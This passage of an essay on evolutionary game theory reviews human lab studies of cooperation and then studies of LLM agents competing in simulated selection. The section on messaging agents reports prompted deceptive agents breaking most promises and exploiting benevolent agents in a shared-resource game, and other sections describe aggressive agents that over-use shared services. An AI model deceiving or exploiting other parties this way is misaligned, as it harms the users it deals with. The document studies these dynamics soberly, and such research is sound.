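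These experiments show that arbitrary labels are enough to create inequality, but not that actual inequalities between castes or sexes began this way, because force, property and law also maintain those. Laws and threats can be part of a convention, but they change the payoffs, so a model in which people differ only in colour leaves out much of what maintains actual inequalities.

### What people do in repeated dilemmas

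If exploitation mainly reflected fixed types of people, changing the rules of a game should make little difference to how often people cooperate. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed laboratory evidence in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018) and found that people cooperate more when another round is more likely. They also found that the possibility of a cooperative equilibrium is not enough, because cooperation also depends on how risky it is to try.

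They measured the risk by the basin of attraction of ALLD, which is the threshold share that reciprocators must exceed to do better than defectors (1/17 in the earlier example with TFT). In an experiment of their own from 2011, Dal Bó and Fréchette set T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied R and δ. The resulting basins are:

| Chance of another round (δ) | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
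| **1/2** | 100% | 72% | 38% |
| **3/4** | 81% | 27% | 16% |

Participants played many games with changing partners. Where the basin was 100%, cooperation became rare as they gained experience. Cooperation also stayed low where the basin was 72% or 81%, although mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in those games. Where the basin was 16%, cooperation reached high levels. A basin below one half made cooperation more likely but did not guarantee it.

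The same people would presumably have looked cooperative in one version of the game and exploitative in another. Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand examined personality more directly in *Who cooperates in repeated games* (2014). People who gave away more in a separate task cooperated more only in repeated games without a cooperative equilibrium, where cooperation could not sustain itself.

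People use different strategies in the same game. When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants in a 2019 study to specify a complete plan, most chose ALLD, TFT or Grim, which cooperates until the first defection and then never again. This isn't evidence of a stable mixture, because laboratory sessions are short and participants are still learning. Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder found that a simple learning model could predict cooperation in new experiments. In their model, participants' experience in earlier games affects only their first move in the next one.

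These results support the theory of reciprocity better than the theory of an exploitative minority. But the participants are mostly students playing for modest sums, and a type that makes up 1–3% of the population would barely affect the averages. Ene and colleagues cite studies of students and prisoners in which people with more psychopathic traits cooperated less. A more specific test would be to check Mealey's prediction that sociopaths would do well with randomly assigned, rotating partners and badly when people could choose whom to play with.

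### When behaviour spreads by copying

Blues and Greens learn their demands from others, and students change strategy within an hour. Neither process involves genes, but an ESS analysis can still apply because the replicator equation also describes people who imitate those with higher payoffs. In cultural evolution, a payoff is whatever makes people copy a behaviour, such as income or prestige, rather than the number of surviving offspring, as it is in genetic evolution. A behaviour can therefore spread even if those who adopt it have fewer children.

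Whether victims survive depends on whether points in the bargaining game represent offspring or income. Suppose they represent offspring, children inherit their parents' colour, and people of the same colour split equally. If each colour began as half of the population, Greens would average 40 points and Blues 60. Greens would fall to 40% of the population in one generation and about 30% in two, and the Blues would eventually run out of people to exploit. If points are income, the Greens can stay poor indefinitely without becoming fewer. When the two groups are males and females, the exploited group persists even in genetic models, because each generation starts with roughly equal numbers of each sex.

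Whom people copy also matters. Greens who learn from other Greens see that asking for 30 works best, while a Green who imitates a rich Blue and demands 70 gets nothing. If more than 4/7 of Greens demanded 70 at once, Blues would do best by accepting 30, and the inequality would be reversed instead of abolished.

People don't copy only success. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson proposed that they also have a tendency to adopt whatever most others do, called conformist transmission. It works against anything that depends on being rare. In the Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 8, the advantage of Hawks over Doves is 1 − 4h, where h is the share of Hawks. Adding conformity of strength D gives

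dh/dt = h(1 − h)[1 − 4h − D(1 − 2h)].

Hawks settle at 25% without conformity and at about 17% with D = 0.5, and they disappear once D reaches 1. A culturally transmitted minority of exploiters is therefore harder to maintain than a genetic one with the same payoffs. But conformity makes an unequal convention between groups more secure, because it discourages the first Greens who might hold out for 50.

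Experimentation has the opposite effect. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Arne Traulsen and colleagues measured how people changed strategies in a laboratory game and found that spontaneous changes were more common than many models assume. Frequent spontaneous changes help groups of reciprocators form in a population of defectors, as in Nowak's simulations. They could also produce enough dissenters to overturn an unequal convention, provided the dissenters act at about the same time.

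## Does selection among AI agents favour exploiters?

People can copy software, just as they copy each other's habits. Many people now use AI agents, which are programs that negotiate, buy or schedule for a user with little supervision. Most of these agents run on large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions. If users keep the agents that earn them the most and replace the rest, profitable behaviour spreads, whatever the developers intended.

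*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents that share an online service with limited capacity. An agent that uses as much as it can does more for its own user and leaves less for other users. Those users may then switch to the same agent or tell their own to be more aggressive. The replicator equation can describe this imitation, with users' earnings as the payoff.

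### Strategies written by language models

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such selection would favour aggression in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Language models often play badly when asked for one move at a time, and can fail to notice that an opponent is copying them. So Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete strategies in words, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into computer programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three kinds of request: a plain request, one that also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy, and one that described a real-world situation without mentioning game theory.

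The strategies then competed in a Moran process. Each of 12 agents had an attitude and drew one of the 25 strategies for that attitude at random for each match of 1,000 rounds. An agent's fitness was its total payoff against all the others, and each run lasted until only one attitude was left.

With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned these average payoffs per round:

| | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
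|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Neutral** | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Aggressive** | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

An aggressive agent exploits a cooperative one, earning 2.09 and leaving its partner with 1.55 instead of 3.00. But cooperative agents earn 3.00 with each other, so a rare aggressive agent can't spread among them. In an aggressive population, the residents earn 1.81 and any newcomer earns 1.55, so aggression is an ESS, as Willis and colleagues point out. ALLD and TFT have the same two stable outcomes, and neither includes lasting exploitation.

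When the three attitudes started out equally common, 14% of 100 runs ended with only aggressive agents. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, 66% of runs ended that way, almost exactly the aggressive agents' starting share (67%). This is because all three types average a payoff of about 1.94 in that starting population, so selection initially favours none of them.

### Newer models, and what noise changes

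Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test in May with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs per condition. The four models and three kinds of request gave 12 combinations. When the attitudes started out equally common and no moves went wrong, cooperation was the most frequent outcome in ten combinations, and neutral agents came first in the other two.

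However, cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly that chance largely decides which of them takes over. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the plain request, each took over in 49% of runs. The share of runs that end in aggression is more informative, and it ranged from 2% to 27% across the 12 combinations. Chance alone would give 33%, so selection worked against aggression in every combination.

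When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and there were no mistakes, between 12% and 65% of runs ended in aggression, always below the starting share of 67%. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the range was 52% to 77%, and only three combinations, all with Google's Gemini models, exceeded the starting share. Mistakes removed most of the disadvantage of aggression but usually did not make it an advantage. Willis and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because a deliberate defection is harder to distinguish from an accident when accidents are common.

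The ESS conditions help explain why the combinations differ so much. With the plain request, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents earned 1.00 against each other, while a cooperative agent earned 1.89 against them, so cooperative agents can invade. Only 12% of the runs that began with an aggressive majority and no mistakes stayed aggressive. With the real-world scenario, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive agents earned 1.29 against each other, while a cooperative agent earned 0.99 against them, so aggression resists cooperative invaders. There, 65% of runs ended in aggression.

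Each company's own model wrote the code for its strategies, so these comparisons mix the quality of a strategy with the quality of its program. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a study of four Chinese models, used GPT-5.4 Mini to write all the programs. Cooperation was the most common outcome in six of 12 combinations, and in nine of them when a different model wrote the code. In runs with an equal start and no mistakes, aggression never won more than 23% of the time. The finding that aggression does poorly is therefore more reliable than any count of how often cooperation beats neutrality.

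### Larger groups and larger populations

All those matches were between two agents, so a cooperative agent could stop cooperating with anyone who exploited it. In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues tested larger groups. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models and asked it for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. Users played in groups of four or 64. They tended to copy those who had earned more, but occasionally changed at random.

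In the public goods game, members can contribute to a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, taking too much leaves less for later rounds. The table shows the final share of users who asked for group-minded strategies. Efficiency measures how well groups did, with 100% as the best possible result.

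| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Common resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of group-minded agents by chance, and such groups earn enough that other users copy them. In large groups, selfish strategies took over. Efficiency in the public goods game was only 4%, which left little cooperation to exploit, so the result resembles a population of defectors more than a lasting mixture of exploiters and victims.

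The first version of that study also reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when users asked for selfish behaviour. This seems to conflict with Zúñiga Bolívar's results, but part of the difference may be that newer models follow instructions better. Mistral 7B, one of the older models, wrote much the same strategies whether it was asked to exploit others or help the group, so its "selfish" agents did less damage. The revised version compares only three recent models and drops the claim about newer models. Group size is a better explanation for the contrast with Zúñiga Bolívar, who studied only pairs.

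Population size matters too, and can have the opposite effect. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play in groups of six without giving them attitudes. Each agent started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised less than 120 in total, everyone risked losing what they had kept.

Within a group, whoever contributes less ends up with more, whether or not the group reaches its target, unless failure means everyone is certain to lose everything. Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate imitation. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. This model usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Under this selection, with a 90% risk of loss, groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when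 models were chosen at random.

In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was 50% or 90%. Gemini almost always contributed exactly its fair share. Qwen agents still did better than others in their own group, but their groups failed more often, while Gemini agents in other groups succeeded. Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma likewise did well only in very small populations, where beating one's partner matters more than earning a high score.

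### An ESS test on agents that can send messages

Real agents can also make promises. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave one model, Gemma 3, three different instructions. Neutral agents simply tried to maximise their payoff. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and consider misleading their partner. Benevolent agents were told to care equally about both payoffs, avoid deceiving their partner and defend themselves against exploitation. Pairs played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a 10% chance that any move would be reversed. The average payoffs per round were:

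| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The agents' behaviour provides a check on the order of the rows. Given the reversed moves, two agents that always tried to defect would earn 1.29 each, and only the type in the middle row earns close to that against its own kind, with 1.45. The paper doesn't state whether these agents could send messages, but the payoffs fit only the results with messages. Benevolent agents earn the most in every column, so selection should lead to a benevolent population, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues found when they allowed messages. Without messages, neutral agents were most often the stable type.

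Of the three strategies, only benevolence is evolutionarily stable. Benevolent agents earn 1.90 against each other, while a neutral newcomer earns 1.84 against them and a deceptive one 1.63. Neutral agents earn 2.33 against each other, but a benevolent newcomer earns 2.34 against them. Deceptive agents earn 1.45 against each other, less than a benevolent or neutral newcomer would earn against them.

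The margins between neutral and benevolent agents are small, and each pairing played only 15 games. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues repeatedly resampled the games, benevolence was stable in 70% of the samples. The case against deception is stronger, since a deceiver among neutral agents earns 1.69 while the residents earn 2.33.

However, the benevolent agents were not especially generous. The payoffs between neutral and benevolent agents are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 2.34, R = 2.33, P = 1.90 and S = 1.84. When the two types met, the benevolent agent earned half a point more per round. One-sided defection gives the defector 5 points and the cooperator 0, so the benevolent agent defected on a cooperating partner more often than the neutral agent did, and the gap was 10% of rounds. If these small differences are real, the benevolent agents mildly exploited the neutral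 ones, and selection would eliminate the neutral agents, which would end the exploitation but lower the average payoff from 2.33 to 1.90.

### Why messages help honest pairs and a lone deceiver

Without messages, an agent can't tell whether its partner defected by accident. In one game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe, two neutral agents took turns retaliating, much as two TFT players do after a mistake, and ended up defecting permanently. In a game with messages, one agent announced a defection but said it hoped to cooperate afterwards, and both soon cooperated. Across games, after mutual defection, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation from 9% to 22%.

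Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In a pair, the victim could see this and stop cooperating, so lying brought little lasting benefit.

The second game involved four agents who shared a supply of apples. In each round, an agent could harvest apples for itself or clean up pollution, which earned nothing but kept the apples growing. At least two agents had to clean in a typical round to keep pollution from building up. Each agent's average payoff per round was:

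| Group | Without messages: lone agent | Without messages: each of the others | With messages: lone agent | With messages: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One deceptive, three benevolent** | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| **One deceptive, three neutral** | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| **One benevolent, three deceptive** | 1.86 | 2.64 | 0.79 | 3.32 |

Allowing messages nearly doubled a lone deceiver's payoff among benevolent agents and reduced the benevolent agents' payoffs by about a third. Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The benevolent agents cleaned in 71–78% of rounds with messages, up from 62–63% without them, and the deceiver took much of the extra harvest. They couldn't withhold clean conditions from the deceiver without also harming each other.

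This is strong evidence that deceivers can invade, but doing better than one's groupmates isn't the same as passing the ESS test. When deceivers are rare, most benevolent agents are in groups with no deceivers. Such a group would have to earn a total of about 28.5 per round for its members to match a deceiver's 7.13. The most productive mixed group earned only 11.5, so rare deceivers would almost certainly spread.

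Whether deceivers would take over depends on how much they earn in a group of four deceivers. If they earn less than 0.79 each because nobody cleans, a benevolent newcomer does better than the average deceiver, even though it does worse than the three deceivers in its own group. The two types could then persist together, as in the snowdrift game. If four deceivers earn more than 0.79 each, benevolent agents can't invade, and exploitation ends when there are no benevolent agents left to exploit.

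### Large differences between models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models weren't consistently more or less cooperative. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

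The ranking of companies by how cooperative their models are can change just as quickly. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, simulated selection in a donation game and found OpenAI's GPT-4o less cooperative than models from Anthropic and Google. In Zúñiga Bolívar's May study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models. A single update could therefore change the behaviour of a large share of deployed agents, whereas in most evolutionary models new strategies start out rare.

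Models that cooperate at similar rates can also have different weaknesses. In ten-round games whose length the models knew, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Against a partner that cooperates 57% of the time in the last round, defecting in that round earns 3.28 points on average and cooperating earns 1.71. Selection would favour models that defect in the last round until few partners still cooperated in it.

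### What the simulations leave out

In most of these studies, the researchers set the agents' dispositions with a few words in a prompt, and the effect of such words is unreliable. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by a constant, which shouldn't affect how a payoff-maximising agent plays. Cooperation changed anyway, sometimes in opposite directions for different models. At the smallest stakes, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Huynh and colleagues avoided assigning attitudes, but the winner in their larger population changed when they removed some of the competing models.

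The small number of types is a particular problem for a study of exploitation. In the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues and in Zúñiga Bolívar's extensions, an aggressive agent draws a new strategy from its set of 25 for each match. Selection therefore acts on the average aggressive strategy, so a single unusually effective exploiter can't spread. Because their Moran processes also had no mutation and ran until one attitude remained, they can show which type tends to win but not whether exploiters and victims could persist together.

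Every study simulated the selection itself. The model with 512 users assumes that people can see what others earn and copy the successful ones. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any reason to prefer an agent other than payoff. These factors could slow the spread of exploitative agents, or keep exploited agents in use after they stop being profitable.

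Testing the claim would require records from a real market in which agents deal with each other repeatedly. The records would need to include each agent's model version and instructions, what both sides did and earned, and when users changed agents. Researchers could then check whether users switch to agents that earn more. Randomly assigning agents to users would help separate an agent's success from its user's skill or bargaining power.

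To find out whether exploiters can last as a minority, researchers would need to check whether exploitative agents earn more than their victims in markets where exploiters are rare, and less in similar markets where exploiters are common. They would also need to check where the victims come from, because if inexperienced users keep replacing the exploited ones who leave, exploitation could continue for years without any evolutionarily stable mixture of agents.
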